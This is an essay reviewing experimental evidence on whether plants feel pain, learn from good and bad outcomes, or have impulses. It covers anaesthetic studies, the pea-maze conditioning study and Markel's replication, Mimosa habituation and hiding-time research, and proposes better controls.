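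Both plants and animals have an alarm system that detects damage in one place and prepares parts of the body that the damage has not reached. Abraham Koo, one of Toyota's co-authors, says in University of Missouri's *Plants capable of rapid, long-distance defensive signaling to warn leaves of danger* that plants and animals evolved this ability independently, which would make the two alarms alike in the way that bird and insect wings are. Robinson, Mallatt and Draguhn reject even this comparison, because they think plant damage responses differ from the animal pain system in their details and context. They seem right about pain but too strict about the alarm, which does a similar job in a leaf and in a leg. However, even in animals an alarm can do that job without any feeling, as when a spinal reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove.

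### What do anaesthetics take away?

Ether makes people unconscious and stops some plants from moving. In 2018 the plant physiologist Ken Yokawa and colleagues gave anaesthetics to several plant species, including *Mimosa*, which folds its leaflets when touched, and the Venus flytrap. Under ether, the *Mimosa* leaves stayed open and the traps did not shut. The effect wore off after the ether was gone.

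Nick describes how some people infer from such results that a plant's responses to damage correspond to pain, because anaesthetics suppress those responses as well as pain in humans. Robinson, Mallatt and Draguhn accept that anaesthetics affect plants, both locally, in the activity of ion channels, and more widely, in jasmonate signalling. But they point out that most anaesthetics act on several targets that many forms of life share. In humans these drugs stop pain because they interfere with the neurons that pain depends on. In another organism, they will interfere with whatever the affected cells do there, so the fact that they suppress a plant's responses doesn't show that those responses correspond to pain.

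Touching one of a flytrap's trigger hairs normally starts an action potential, and two within about 30 seconds close the trap. Hedrich and Kreuzer (2025), in *The power of ionic movements in plants*, report that under ether a touch still raises calcium inside the hair, but neither the calcium signal nor the electrical one spreads into the trap. They suspect that ether blocks the flytrap's version of GLR3.6. If so, ether affects the trap more like a dentist's injection, which blocks the signal from a tooth while the patient stays awake, than like a general anaesthetic, under which signals from a wound still reach the nervous system. Because the signal doesn't spread into the trap, the experiment can't show whether the plant would have felt it.

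František Baluška and Yokawa suggest a way to look for a deeper similarity between how anaesthetics affect plants and how they affect animals. One target of anaesthetics in neurons is the lipid raft, a patch of membrane that contains the enzyme phospholipase D. Plants have this enzyme in their own rafts, and fluorescent markers and mutant plants could be used to test whether anaesthetics have an effect there. The test is fair, but a positive result would only add another shared target to those their critics already accept. It would not show that the target does in plants what it does in a brain.

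Baluška and Yokawa also argue that plants make their own anaesthetics, citing ethylene, a gas that plants produce under stress and that doctors used to put patients to sleep until about 1930. The critics answer that ethylene is a hormone in plants, and that its effect on a human brain does not show what it does in a leaf. Many painkillers found in plants, such as the opiates in poppies, act on the animals that eat the plants. When an injured animal seeks out a painkiller, its choice of the drug over something else is some evidence that it is in pain, but a plant that releases ethylene when cut makes no such choice.

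Stopping a leaf from folding with an anaesthetic shows only that the drug interrupts some step between the touch and the movement. We would learn more if a drugged plant still responded to a wound with slow waves and jasmonate but no longer adjusted its defences to its other needs. That would at least resemble the human case, in which an anaesthetic removes the feeling but leaves the reflex.

### Clicks from thirsty plants

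In Roald Dahl's story "The Sound Machine" (1949), a man builds a device that lets him hear roses shriek as his neighbour prunes them. In 2023 Itzhak Khait, Lilach Hadany and colleagues at Tel Aviv University reported that microphones placed near tomato and tobacco plants had picked up short clicks, too high-pitched for people to hear. Plants short of water and plants with cut stems clicked much more often than healthy ones.

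The likely cause is cavitation. As the soil dries, leaves keep losing water and pull harder on the columns of water in the xylem. Eventually a column breaks, a bubble forms, and the sudden release of tension makes a click. Cutting a stem can also cause clicks, because it lets air into the xylem. Timber also gives off ultrasound as it dries, long after the tree has died.

Animals evolved to cry because of the effect on whoever hears them, but plants could click without having evolved to do so. The clicks may still be useful to others. A farmer with the right microphone could tell which plants need water, and an insect with sharp hearing might avoid laying its eggs on a dry one. But people can also tell from a rumbling stomach that someone is hungry, and stomachs don't rumble in order to inform them. To make a case that the clicks are signals, a researcher would have to show that plants click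 in ways that the breaking of water columns does not explain, and that the plants benefit when others respond. Even then, the clicks would be evidence of communication, which is possible without feeling.

### Does it matter that plants have no neurons?

Critics of the idea that plants feel pain often argue that plants have no neurons or brain, so nothing in them could turn a damage signal into an experience. Defenders reply that this proves little if what matters is what a system does rather than what it is made of. The critics' own reasoning gives this reply some support. Robinson, Mallatt and Draguhn accept that birds feel pain, even though birds have no cortex like that of mammals, because other parts of the bird brain perform the same function. Based on their behaviour, they also accept that arthropods and cephalopods such as the octopus feel pain, although these animals' nervous systems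 evolved separately from ours. Since they give function more weight than anatomy in both cases, they need to explain why they still require neurons for pain.

They have one, though it falls short of proof. In every animal they accept, nerve cells bring together signals from the whole body and let them affect one another within a fraction of a second. Baluška and Yokawa think that long-distance electrical signals do something similar in plants and unite each plant into a "single cognitive self". Nick asks whether a plant has a unified body or is more like a collective of fairly independent cells. Rosciglione shows that someone can defend plant behaviour without saying that plants are unified in this way. She argues that plants integrate many signals and regulate themselves flexibly without any centre, and she doesn't claim that they are conscious.

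Defenders who appeal to function also have to show that the wound signal does what pain does. So far, experiments have shown only that the plant detects damage, signals it through much of its body and prepares other leaves for attack. This preparation may outlast the wound, which raises the question of memory, but like acclimation to cold, it doesn't depend on anything the plant did beforehand. The experiments don't show that a wound makes a plant less likely to repeat what led to it. They also don't show that the plant feels the wound, and recording more voltages would not settle whether it does.

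Whether a plant can learn from a wound is easier to investigate than whether it feels pain, but the experiments on *Arabidopsis* could not test this. Caterpillars or scissors damaged the plants regardless of what the plants had been doing, so the damage could not serve as punishment for a particular action.

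## Can plants learn from good and bad outcomes?

A reinforcement signal changes later behaviour, so the evidence for one in plants has to come from learning experiments. Habituation, the simplest kind of learning, is a decline in response to a repeated harmless stimulus. In Pavlovian learning, an organism learns that one stimulus predicts another. In operant learning, it learns that an action brings an outcome, as the lever-pressing rat does. Only operant learning would show that a plant has reward or punishment in the psychologist's sense.

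### Mimosa plants that stop folding

*Mimosa pudica* folds its leaflets when touched, which probably protects them from animals that eat them but reduces the plant's photosynthesis by up to 40 per cent while they stay folded. *Habituation as optimal filtering* notes that *Mimosa* reopens its leaves during rain, even as drops keep hitting them. In 1873, the botanist Pfeffer described how the plant's response declines with repeated touch. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier (2016), in *Learning in Plants*, recount a later experiment in which leaflets that had stopped closing when a drop of water hit them still closed when a finger touched them.

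In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014) tested potted plants with a drop that they could repeat exactly. They put each plant in a holder on a steel rail and let it fall 15 centimetres onto a foam base, which at first made all its leaves close. In the main experiment, 56 plants each received seven sets of 60 drops in one day, with 5 or 10 seconds between drops. Half of the plants lived in dim light and half in light about two and a half times as bright. An observer measured three leaves on each plant from tip to tip before and after each set.

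Leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops, and with further training they stopped closing at all. The plants in dim light habituated faster and opened their leaves wider. Gagliano and colleagues had expected this, because a plant short of light loses more by closing. Plants that got one drop in the morning and another eight hours later closed about as much the second time, so a single drop was not enough to teach them anything.

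A leaf might also stop closing because it is exhausted. To test for this, the experimenters shook the trained plants for five seconds, and the leaves folded. Ten minutes later they dropped the plants another 60 times, and the leaves were as open at the end as they had been before the shaking. The experimenters called this a dishabituation test, but psychologists usually keep that term for cases in which the old stimulus triggers the response again after a new one. These plants responded to the new stimulus but still did not respond to the old one, which is called stimulus specificity.

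In a 2017 commentary, Robert Biegler argued that the evidence for habituation was insufficient. According to *Plants learn and remember* (Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski, 2017), he objected that the experiment had left out several standard criteria for habituation and that the plants might have had motor fatigue. Gagliano and colleagues reply that they never set out to test every criterion, that earlier studies of *Mimosa* had covered several of the missing ones, and that the leaves still folded when shaken, which exhausted leaves could not have done. They also note that Biegler admitted that fatigue does not easily explain all the results.

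The shaking test rules out complete exhaustion, but a partly exhausted leaf might ignore a drop and still respond to a stronger jolt. Gagliano and colleagues chose a shake that closed untrained leaves as effectively as a single drop did, but the shake could still have been stronger, because both may have been well above what a fresh leaf needs to close. A better test would habituate some plants to dropping and others to shaking, then give each group the other stimulus. If fatigue were the explanation, plants habituated to the stronger stimulus should not respond to the weaker one.

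The claim that the plants remembered their training for weeks is less well supported. After six days, the plants in dim light kept their leaves as open as they had at the end of training, while those in bright light had lost 23 per cent of the effect. The experimenters measured the leaves only after all 60 drops, and they concede that the plants might simply have habituated again during those drops. But they also noticed that some plants no longer closed fully, and that others reopened after two or three drops.

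The researchers then moved plants from dim light to bright light, and from bright to dim, and tested 26 of them after 28 undisturbed days. After the first train of drops, the plants now in bright light opened their leaves about as far as they had at the end of their original training, but also about as far as they had after the very first train of their lives. This result is equally consistent with a memory that lasted four weeks and with plants forgetting everything and learning again within 60 drops. The plants now in dim light opened wider than before, but dim light had also made leaves open wider in the first experiment. The control plants can't show which explanation is right because they got only one drop. The experiment needed untrained plants of the same age that went through a full train in the new light.

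*Mimosa* probably does habituate, but this needn't involve reward or punishment. Nothing good or bad followed the drops, and a cell that responds less each time a stimulus recurs would produce the same behaviour without registering that the stimulus was harmless. To test for sensitivity to outcomes, an experimenter could cut a leaflet after every tenth drop on some plants, and cut leaflets on others just as often but at unrelated times. If the first group kept closing in response to drops and the second stopped, the damage would be affecting the response because drops predicted it, which would already be Pavlovian learning.

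### Peas in a maze

Pavlov's dogs salivated at the smell of food without any training, so the food was an unconditioned stimulus. After Pavlov had repeatedly started a metronome before feeding them, they salivated at the metronome alone. The metronome had become a conditioned stimulus.

Researchers tried to condition plants in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly by pairing a signal with a touch that makes *Mimosa* fold its leaves. Adelman (2018), in *On the Conditioning of Plants*, found few such studies, with mixed results, and *Debunking a myth* adds that nobody had replicated any of the positive ones. The studies often lacked a control group that received both stimuli at unrelated times. Repeated touches may make a plant more responsive to everything, and without that group an experimenter could mistake this for learning that the signal predicts a touch.

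In *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016), Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues used slower stimuli, which suit plants better. They grew each garden pea in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe, so that its shoot eventually had to grow into the left or right arm. Blue light, which pea shoots grow towards, replaced Pavlov's food, and air from a small fan replaced the metronome. In a pilot experiment with lights in both arms, the fan had no significant effect on which arm 30 seedlings grew into.

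Training lasted three days, with three sessions a day. In each session the fan ran for 90 minutes. The light came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on for an hour, so the two overlapped for 30 minutes. One group had the fan and the light in the same arm, and the other had them in opposite arms. Between sessions, the experimenters changed which arms the fan and light were in, so only the fan's position indicated where the light would appear. By the end of training, the shoots were about a centimetre below the fork.

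On the fourth day there was no light. The experimenters left 19 peas undisturbed as controls and exposed the other 26 to the fan alone for three 90-minute sessions. The next morning, all 19 controls had grown into the arm where the light had last shone. Eight of the 13 peas trained with the fan and light together had grown towards the fan, and nine of the 13 trained with them apart had grown away from it. Gagliano and colleagues called this the first unequivocal evidence that plants learn by association.

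On the test day, they had placed the fan so that it always "predicted" light in the arm opposite the last light. This was sensible, because otherwise a pea that simply grew towards the last light would have seemed to have learned. But if the moving air merely disrupted the shoots' growth towards the last light, so that they went left or right at random, about half of the peas in each group would still have ended up in the "correct" arm. The controls had no fan on the last day, so comparing the peas with them doesn't rule this out. Nor does the pilot, which had light in both arms.

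The paper's statistical tests compare the peas that had the fan with the controls. The differences are large, with P values below 0.003, so the fan very probably changed something. The evidence that the peas learned from the fan where to grow is much weaker. Altogether, 17 of the 26 grew the correct way, and 26 coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven about one time in six. In a second experiment, 11 of the 18 peas that had the same daytime training grew the correct way. The combined result is 28 out of 44, and coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven about one time in ten. A group trained with the fan and light in unrelated positions would have shown how the fan affects peas that have learned nothing from it.

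The second experiment also varied the time of day. The experimenters used cycles of light and temperature to set the internal clocks of 83 seedlings, so that the same sessions fell during the day for some plants, partly outside it for others and at night for the rest. The fan drew 61 per cent of the tested plants in the day group, 47 per cent in the mixed group and 20 per cent in the night group. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that peas learn only during their own day. However, the share of undisturbed controls that grew towards the last light also fell, from 100 per cent in the day group to 46 per cent in the mixed group and 70 per cent in the night group. Because the light itself attracted the plants so weakly in those two groups, the experiment was a poor test of whether they had learned to expect it.

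### Markel's replication

Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more peas and stricter blinding in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020). In the original experiment, one of the two scorers had also set up the test but only wrote down the scores. Markel removed the fans and lights, put the mazes in random order on a bench and left the room. An observer with no other part in the experiment then scored the plants.

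The fan had no detectable effect. Markel compared 60 control peas with 61 trained with the fan and light together, and 40 controls with 42 trained with the fan and light apart. He found no significant difference in either case. He also tested whether moving air attracts, repels or confuses peas by trying the fan on some that had been trained with a moving light and no fan. It made no significant difference to where they grew.

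But his controls behaved differently from those in the original study. They had only a slight tendency to grow towards where the light had last been, and it was statistically significant in only one group. He also had to exclude about 40 per cent of his plants, because they had entered an arm before the test day or had still not entered one after it. He used Green Arrow peas because he could not get the original variety, Massey Gem.

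Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that Markel's experiment could not have worked because an unconditioned stimulus has to produce its response every time, and his light did not. They suspected stray light was the cause, because his mazes were close together in a growth cabinet, where light could leak from one maze into another or reflect off the walls. Their own mazes had stood about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room.

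Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, accepts that the weak response made learning harder to detect and that his plants had more background light. But after adjusting photographs of the two set-ups to a common brightness scale, he concluded that most of the apparent difference in light came from the cameras. He also finds the original experiment's control results surprising. Every control plant grew towards the side that had last been lit, many hours after a single hour of light and despite earlier sessions with light from the other side. Most experiments on growth towards light keep the light on one side for at least three hours, and *Arabidopsis* seedlings have barely begun to bend after one. In the maze, the light also comes mostly from above, and pea shoots swing in circles as they grow.

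If the last light hardly influences where a pea grows, a failure to find learning about that light is weak evidence that peas can't learn. Markel's experiment weakens the support for the original result but does not refute it, because the comparison with the controls depended on the controls' perfect score. Neither laboratory measured how the shoots bent while the light was on. The light could have been a good unconditioned stimulus in Markel's cabinet even if its effect didn't last until the test, just as food can make a dog salivate at every meal even if the dog shows no sign of it the next morning.

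Cvrčková and Konrádová, in *Associative learning in plants*, suggest another reason for the difference. Before training, the original peas grew under white fluorescent tubes and Markel's grew under red and blue LEDs, which lack some of the colours that plants detect. Light during early growth can change a plant's shape and later responses. They did not test this on peas, and they add that learning that depends on such details may not matter much to plants outside the laboratory.

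A laboratory at the University of Murcia in Spain, led by the philosopher Paco Calvo, set out to repeat the experiment between 2018 and 2022 with seeds and methods from the original team. It planned to register its analysis in advance and to film the peas throughout, because the opaque pipe hides the shoots. The film could show, for example, whether a pea leans towards the fan before the light comes on, which would be better evidence of expectation than the arm it ends up in. The laboratory's account of the project gives no outcome. In the atlas of replications kept by the research-training organisation FORRT, the entry for the original paper, *Learning by Association in Plants*, records a single attempt, Markel's, and classes it as failed.

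In a 2023 commentary, Baciadonna, Macri and Giurfa, who study learning and consciousness in honeybees, concluded that all the studies reporting associative learning in plants either lack essential controls or have not proved replicable. They leave open whether plants can learn and call for more experiments. That seems right for the peas. Even a successful replication would show only that peas can learn to associate a fan with light.

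### Tomatoes, ultrasound and drought

*Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* (Farkas, Király and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured gene activity instead of movement. The researchers exposed tomato plants to simulated drought, five minutes of ultrasound, both, or neither. The ultrasound was at 30 kilohertz, within the range of the clicks that dry tomato plants give off. To simulate drought, they watered the plants with a solution of polyethylene glycol, which makes water harder for roots to take up. Five or ten days later, they gave some of the plants in each group ultrasound or drought alone. Two days after that, they measured the activity of four selected genes.

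If a plant had learned that ultrasound predicts drought, ultrasound alone should then affect its genes the way drought does. Farkas and colleagues report such an association for three of the four genes. The experiment used 168 plants, but each measurement came from only three plants per treatment, so one or two unusual plants could greatly affect the result.

The pairing is also a problem. The plants received the two stimuli as a pair only once, and the ultrasound always came before the drought. For two of the genes, Farkas and colleagues treated ultrasound as the signal and drought as the event it predicted. For the other two, they reversed the roles, so the supposed signal came after the event it was meant to predict. Animals can learn from a single pairing, and some learn a little from stimuli in reverse order, but both kinds of learning are harder to demonstrate and need better controls.

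An ideal signal would have no effect on these genes before training, but ultrasound alone altered gene activity, as expected if it mildly stresses the plant. After a drought, a tomato plant might respond more strongly to any further stress. To separate this from learning, Farkas and colleagues would have needed plants that received ultrasound and drought several days apart before the final ultrasound. If those plants responded in the same way as plants that had received the two together, the pairing made no difference. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an earlier stress alters later gene activity in tomatoes for some days, but weak evidence that the plants learned to associate ultrasound with drought.

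### Does Mimosa count days?

*Mimosa* also folds its leaves at night and opens them by day, and its leaves move somewhat during the dark hours. Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, put plants on a repeating three-day schedule, with light for half of each of the first two days and none on the third. At first the plants moved no differently before dark days than before light ones. Over 15 days, they came to move more in the early hours, before the lamps were due, on days when light was coming than on days when it was not.

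The plants could have been following elapsed time instead of counting. To test this, Vishton and Bartosh shortened each day from 24 hours to 20, and the pattern carried over immediately. After each three-day cycle, they then changed the day length at random to between 10 and 32 hours. The plants showed the main features of the pattern when days lasted between 12 and 24 hours, though less regularly. Vishton and Bartosh conclude that plants may be able to register how many times the light has come on, and ask for a replication with additional controls.

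Internal clocks offer a less surprising explanation. Plants have clocks with a period of about a day, which adjust to the light around them and let a plant prepare for dawn. Many of these clocks can also follow a 20-hour day, so the second phase of the experiment does not rule out this explanation. The random days are harder for a clock to follow, and the plants' behaviour did become more variable during them.

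The recent past could also produce a three-day pattern without the plant predicting anything. The early hours of a dark day always follow two days with light, while those of a light day follow a dark day or only one day with light. After two days of light, a plant has more stored sugar and its internal clock is set differently, and either could change how much it moves. This effect might take a couple of weeks to appear while the plant adjusts to having less light. It would look like counting because the amount of sugar the plant has made depends on the number of recent light periods.

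One useful control would be to give other plants the same number of light and dark days in an irregular order. If they also moved less after any two light days in a row, the previous two days of light would be enough to explain the pattern. Another control would be to keep the trained plants in darkness after training. If the three-day pattern continued for a cycle or two, some process in the plant would be tracking the schedule.

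### Has a plant ever repeated an action because it paid?

No published study appears to have demonstrated operant learning in a plant. The experiments described so far could not have done so, because the drops, the light and the drought came whatever the plant did. Adelman's review covers only Pavlovian learning. The lack of evidence may be partly due to how rarely anyone has tested for it.

Many roots branch more when they grow into a patch of soil rich in nitrate, because nitrate acts directly on the root that touches it. This can look like operant learning, but operant learning depends on the organism's own behaviour leading to the outcome, and the root would branch just as much if a gardener had poured the nitrate beside it.

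A proper test needs an action that the plant performs often, that varies, and that has no natural connection with the reward. The swinging of a pea shoot might be suitable. The tip moves in a rough circle several times a day, passing repeatedly through the left and right halves of the space above the pot. The experimenter would keep the plants in dim light, follow each tip with an infrared camera, and switch on a brighter lamp for ten minutes whenever the tip entered the left half. The lamp should shine from directly above, so that the shoot can't grow towards it, and should reach only the lower leaves, so that it doesn't directly alter growth in the moving tip. For half of the plants, the lamp would come on when the tip entered the right half instead.

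Each plant would have a yoked partner, a second pea that gets the same light at the same moments, wherever its own tip is. Any general effect of light on growth would therefore appear in both plants, but only the first plant's movements would trigger the light. If the first plant came to spend more time on the left than its partner did, that would be a first sign of learning.

It would not be enough, because the lamp might make the tip pause. A plant that pauses on the left whenever the light comes on will spend more time there, with no memory of what the left side brought. Its partner will pause too, but in random places. The experimenter would therefore have to test both plants later with the lamp disconnected. The next step would be to reverse the rule, so that the right side brings the light, and then to test again with the lamp disconnected. The main explanations predict different results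 for a plant that first got light on the left:

| Explanation | During training on the left | First test, lamp disconnected | Second test, after the rule is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant learns from the outcome | more time on the left | more time on the left | more time on the right |
| The light makes the tip pause | more time on the left | no preference | no preference |
| The stem happens to lean left | more time on the left | more time on the left | more time on the left |

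The same apparatus could test whether plants learn from punishment. The brighter lamp would stay on unless the tip entered the left half, which would turn it off for ten minutes. A plant that learned from the loss would come to avoid the left, and if the sides were then reversed, it would come to avoid the right. Its yoked partner would lose the same amount of light regardless of where its own tip was.

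A positive result in many plants, repeated in another laboratory, would be good evidence for the kind of reinforcement signal that Bach had in mind. A negative result would be harder to interpret. Rats readily learn to avoid a taste that is followed by sickness, but hardly learn to avoid a flash or a click followed by the same sickness, presumably because food causes sickness more often than noise does. Likewise, a pea may be unable to connect the swing of its shoot with light on its lower leaves, but able to connect the direction in which a root grows with water. The experimenter would have to test that too, watering the whole pot so that the root that triggered the water gets no more than the others.

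## Do plants have impulses?

Impulses can be inborn, so the lack of evidence for operant learning in plants doesn't settle whether plants have impulses. Bach's reason for doubting that they do is that plants "don't act a lot". Whether this is a good reason depends on what an impulse requires.

### A working test

The psychologist Nico Frijda explained emotions as changes in a person's readiness to act. *Impulsive action* (Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld, 2014) applies this idea to unplanned actions. An angry person is ready to do something against somebody, and may then shout, kick or turn away. An observer infers the motive by seeing that these different actions serve the same end. The readiness prepares the person to act but doesn't require an explicit representation of the result, so an impulse in this sense demands less of an organism than a goal does.

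According to Frijda and colleagues, readiness arises when an event affects something the person cares about, such as survival or self-esteem. It tends to persist, to resume after interruptions and to crowd out other actions. Several states of readiness can arise together, and they affect one another because they share the same muscles and attention. Someone who gets an itch while holding hot coffee is better off putting the cup down before scratching. An animal that is both drawn to a place and afraid of it may stop halfway.

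The account also says that people appraise events as pleasant or unpleasant. If we required this of plants, we would need to know whether they feel anything as pleasant or unpleasant before we could ask whether they have impulses. The working test below therefore leaves out feeling and uses only conditions an experimenter could check. Frijda and colleagues did not propose this test, and its last condition goes beyond what they wrote.

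- The tendency depends on an internal need. It grows stronger as the need grows, even if the stimulus stays the same.
- It competes with other tendencies, so that strengthening one weakens another.
- The organism can hold it back when something else matters more, although the need and the stimulus are both present.
- It commits the whole organism. Once a dog chases a rabbit, its legs, eyes and heart all serve the chase.

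A mousetrap meets none of the four conditions. A thermostat meets the first but not the second, since it does only one thing. The third condition is the hardest to specify, even in people. *Clarifying the Role of Negative Emotions in the Origin and Control of Impulsive Actions* points out that Frijda's framework leaves unclear how one action overrides another.

### Plants that move

Speed is a poor guide to whether something has impulses. The Venus flytrap is the obvious reply to Bach because it moves fast enough to catch a fly, but a mousetrap is also fast and has no impulses. The flytrap catches insects mainly for their nitrogen, which is scarce in the bogs where it grows. Yet the usual account, in which a trap closes after two touches in quick succession, leaves out how short of nitrogen the plant is. Each trap also closes by itself while its neighbours stay open. On that account, closing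 is a fixed response to a stimulus. An experimenter could look for evidence of an impulse by giving some plants plenty of nitrogen and starving others of it, then checking whether the starved plants close after a weaker touch.

Seedlings of dodder, a parasitic vine, have almost no root and make very little food for themselves, so they die within days unless they reach a host. In 2006 Justin Runyon, Mark Mescher and Consuelo De Moraes reported that dodder seedlings grow towards the scent of tomato plants, and prefer it to the scent of wheat. Newly sprouted seedlings are always short of food, so we can't tell whether this growth depends on their need for it. The behaviour looks like hunger, and even taste, but a fixed rule of growing towards tomato scent would produce the same result. The case for an impulse would be much stronger if seedlings with extra sugar in their tissues grew less readily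 towards the tomato.

Botanists and psychologists have measured the movements of climbing peas in more detail. A pea's shoot circles, a movement called circumnutation, which brings its tendrils near possible supports, and they coil around whatever they catch. Umberto Castiello's group at the University of Padua films these movements with pairs of infrared cameras. *Temporal dynamics of plant movement under task constraints* (Guerra, Simonetti and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's latest experiment, in which each of 40 peas had a wooden pole either 1.1 or 2 centimetres thick, placed either 5 or 10 centimetres away, with ten plants for each combination. The cameras took a picture every three minutes. The researchers measured movement time from when the tendrils became visible until one touched the pole.

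The experimenters compared the results with Fitts's law, which describes how long people take to reach for things:

movement time = a + b × log₂(2 × distance / width)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the task. A person takes longer to reach a distant target and less time to reach a wide one. The peas also took longer to reach a distant pole but, unlike people, took longer to reach a thick one. In the fitted model, doubling the distance added about 20 hours, and the thicker pole added about 11.

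The simplest explanation is that a plant must grow more to reach a more distant pole. Guerra and colleagues tried to test this by measuring stems and roots. Taller plants had taken longer, but height did not predict the time once the statistical model included which pole each plant had. They concede that this does not separate the limits of growth from control of the movement, and it could hardly do so, because the pole's position largely determines how much the plant must grow. Plants with the thick, distant pole also made more circles than those with the thin, near one, but a movement that takes longer leaves time for more circles.

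For the question of impulses, the experiment's main gap is that it varied the pole but not the plants' need for support, since every plant had the same light, water and nutrients. It also included only plants that reached their pole, so it can't show whether others stopped growing toward it. The result suggests that a pea's approach depends on the pole, but this flexibility could be unrelated to how much the plant needs support.

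A pea climbs to get light, but growing it in the shade would not be enough to show whether a shortage of energy makes it climb. Many plants grow taller when they detect the reddish light that neighbouring leaves reflect, even before those neighbours shade them. This is a response to the light's colour, and it would occur even in a plant with plenty of energy. An experimenter would therefore have to change the plant's sugar reserves while keeping the colour of the light the same during the test.

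Persistence is another mark of impulses in Frijda's account, and peas seem to have it. In *Ascent and Attachment in Pea Plants*, Guerra, Bruno and colleagues (2024) filmed 24 pea plants, some with a pole 12 centimetres away and some without. The two groups moved alike until the third leaf developed. Both then made wider and faster sweeps, and the change was greater in plants that had a pole. Those without one eventually stopped circling and fell over. The researchers suggest that the plant learns by trial and error, with each leaf's unsuccessful reach guiding the next. But the first two leaves have at most one short tendril each, and later leaves have more to reach with, so the plant's reach could improve without information from earlier attempts. Circling is also part of how a pea shoot grows, so a shoot that keeps circling need not be persisting in a search.

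### Do peas have motor intentions?

*Motor cognition in plants* (Bonato, Castiello and colleagues, 2024), the Padua group's review of its earlier work, argues that an "intentional" component drives peas' movements. It calls an action goal-directed when an expectation that the action will bring about a desired outcome drives it. A motor intention includes both the goal and the means of reaching it. This is more than Frijda's readiness to act, so peas could have impulses even if the claim about intentions is wrong.

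Peas approach a real pole but not a photograph of one, and Bonato and colleagues infer that the plants can tell what they can grasp. They also report that peas fail to find a pole when the experimenters lift it out of the soil, which suggests that the roots help to detect it. A photograph has no buried part, so a pea could ignore it without being able to tell whether it is graspable.

In another experiment, researchers grew two pea plants in one pot with a single pole between them. The plant that reached the pole had moved faster, and the other slowed down and turned away. The review calls them "winner" and "loser" and describes the loser as changing direction when it perceived its defeat. But the researchers labeled the plants by which one reached the pole, and a plant that happens to move faster is more likely to reach it. The plants also shared water and nutrients and may have shaded each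 other, any of which could have changed how they moved without either plant intending to influence the other.

*Artificial and biological supports are different for pea plants* (Bonato, Simonetti and colleagues, 2024) compared peas approaching a pole with peas approaching another pea plant. The experiment used 16 plants. Those approaching a living support took a median of 111 minutes to complete each circle, compared with 81 for those approaching a pole. They also made fewer small corrections in the last tenth of the movement, about 116 on average compared with 170. The group concluded that peas can classify objects and may form expectations about what they can do with them. However, the pole was 1.2 centimetres thick, much thicker than a pea stem, and the group had previously found that peas make fewer corrections when approaching thin supports. Thickness alone might therefore explain the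 difference in corrections, though not the slower circles, since peas had approached thin poles faster than thick ones. But a living support also moves and gives off chemicals, which might explain the difference in speed.

In all these experiments the plants moved differently in different situations, which is evidence that something in them registers the difference, such as a pole's thickness or a chemical from a neighbour. To show that a plant expects something, an experimenter would have to change the outcome of its action. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will often stop pressing after the food has made it sick, even if it hasn't yet got any more of that food from the lever. The rat seems to press because of what it expects to get. The Padua experiments have not produced a comparable result, and in them grasping a pole always gives the plant a pole to climb.

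The philosopher Fred Adams argues that plants resemble a garage door with a sensor that stops it from closing on a car. The sensor uses information to control the door, but the door does not think. In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo agree that rigid responses would not be cognitive, but reply that plants respond flexibly to combinations of cues. Their examples include *Arabidopsis* roots that grew down towards a salty layer and then curved upwards before touching it. They caution that the root might simply follow gravity until the salt is strong enough to override it, in which case the comparison with animal behaviour would fail.

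Combining cues also doesn't show whether a plant has impulses. A garage door could respond to both cars and rain without having needs of its own. It would come closer to having an impulse if it responded less readily to these cues when its battery was low.

### A hungry Mimosa keeps its leaves open

*Mimosa* provides better evidence, because researchers have changed the plant's internal state. Folding after a touch reduces the plant's photosynthesis, and in 2011 Jensen, Dill and Cahill reported that the leaves reopen sooner when light is scarce. *Sensitive plant (Mimosa pudica) hiding time depends on individual and state* (Reed-Guy, Gehris and colleagues, 2017) reports that individual plants differed consistently in how long their leaves stayed closed after a touch (their "hiding time"). After six hours without light, the leaves reopened significantly sooner.

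*State dependence, personality, and plants* distinguishes the current light on a plant from the energy the plant has available. The experimenters disturbed leaflets and counted a response when the leaflets closed by more than 70 per cent of their initial width. Leaflets were less likely to close in dim light. They were also less likely to close if the plant had been deprived of energy. The effect of energy deprivation matters more here because a shortage of energy is a condition of the plant itself rather than a stimulus like current light.

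Even the effect of dim light is less obvious than it seems. An open leaf gains little energy in dim light, so if only the immediate gain mattered, a plant would have less reason to keep its leaves open. Staying open makes sense if the plant needs even that small amount of energy, just as a hungry bird may keep feeding near a cat when a well-fed one would fly off.

The deprived plants may have been too weak to fold fully. *Mimosa* folds when cells at the base of a leaflet release ions and lose water, and it uses energy to pump the ions back and reopen. Weak plants should therefore have reopened later, but Reed-Guy and colleagues found that the deprived plants reopened sooner. However, a leaf that folds only partway has less far to move when it reopens, so even a weak plant might reopen sooner. Comparing leaves that had closed equally far would help to rule out weakness.

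If the result holds, *Mimosa* meets the first condition of the working test. It partly meets the next two, because a leaflet can't be folded for protection and open for light at the same time, and a hungry plant sometimes leaves it open after a touch that would otherwise close it. Varying both hunger and the strength of the touch would give stronger evidence of competition. If the two compete, a plant hungry enough to stay open after a gentle touch should still fold after a hard one. The case is weakest on the last condition, because a gentle touch folds a few leaflets and the rest of the plant carries on as before.

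### Roots in steady and changeable soil

Researchers have also used roots to test whether need changes what a plant does. For *Pea plants show risk sensitivity* (2016), Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh cut off the tip of each pea plant's main root so that side roots grew, then guided these into two separate pots. According to The Scientist's *Evidence of risk assessment in plants reported*, both pots had the same average level of nutrients, but the level stayed steady in one and varied in the other. After three months, the researchers weighed the roots and found that the peas had grown more in the variable pot when the average was low, and more in the steady pot when it was high.

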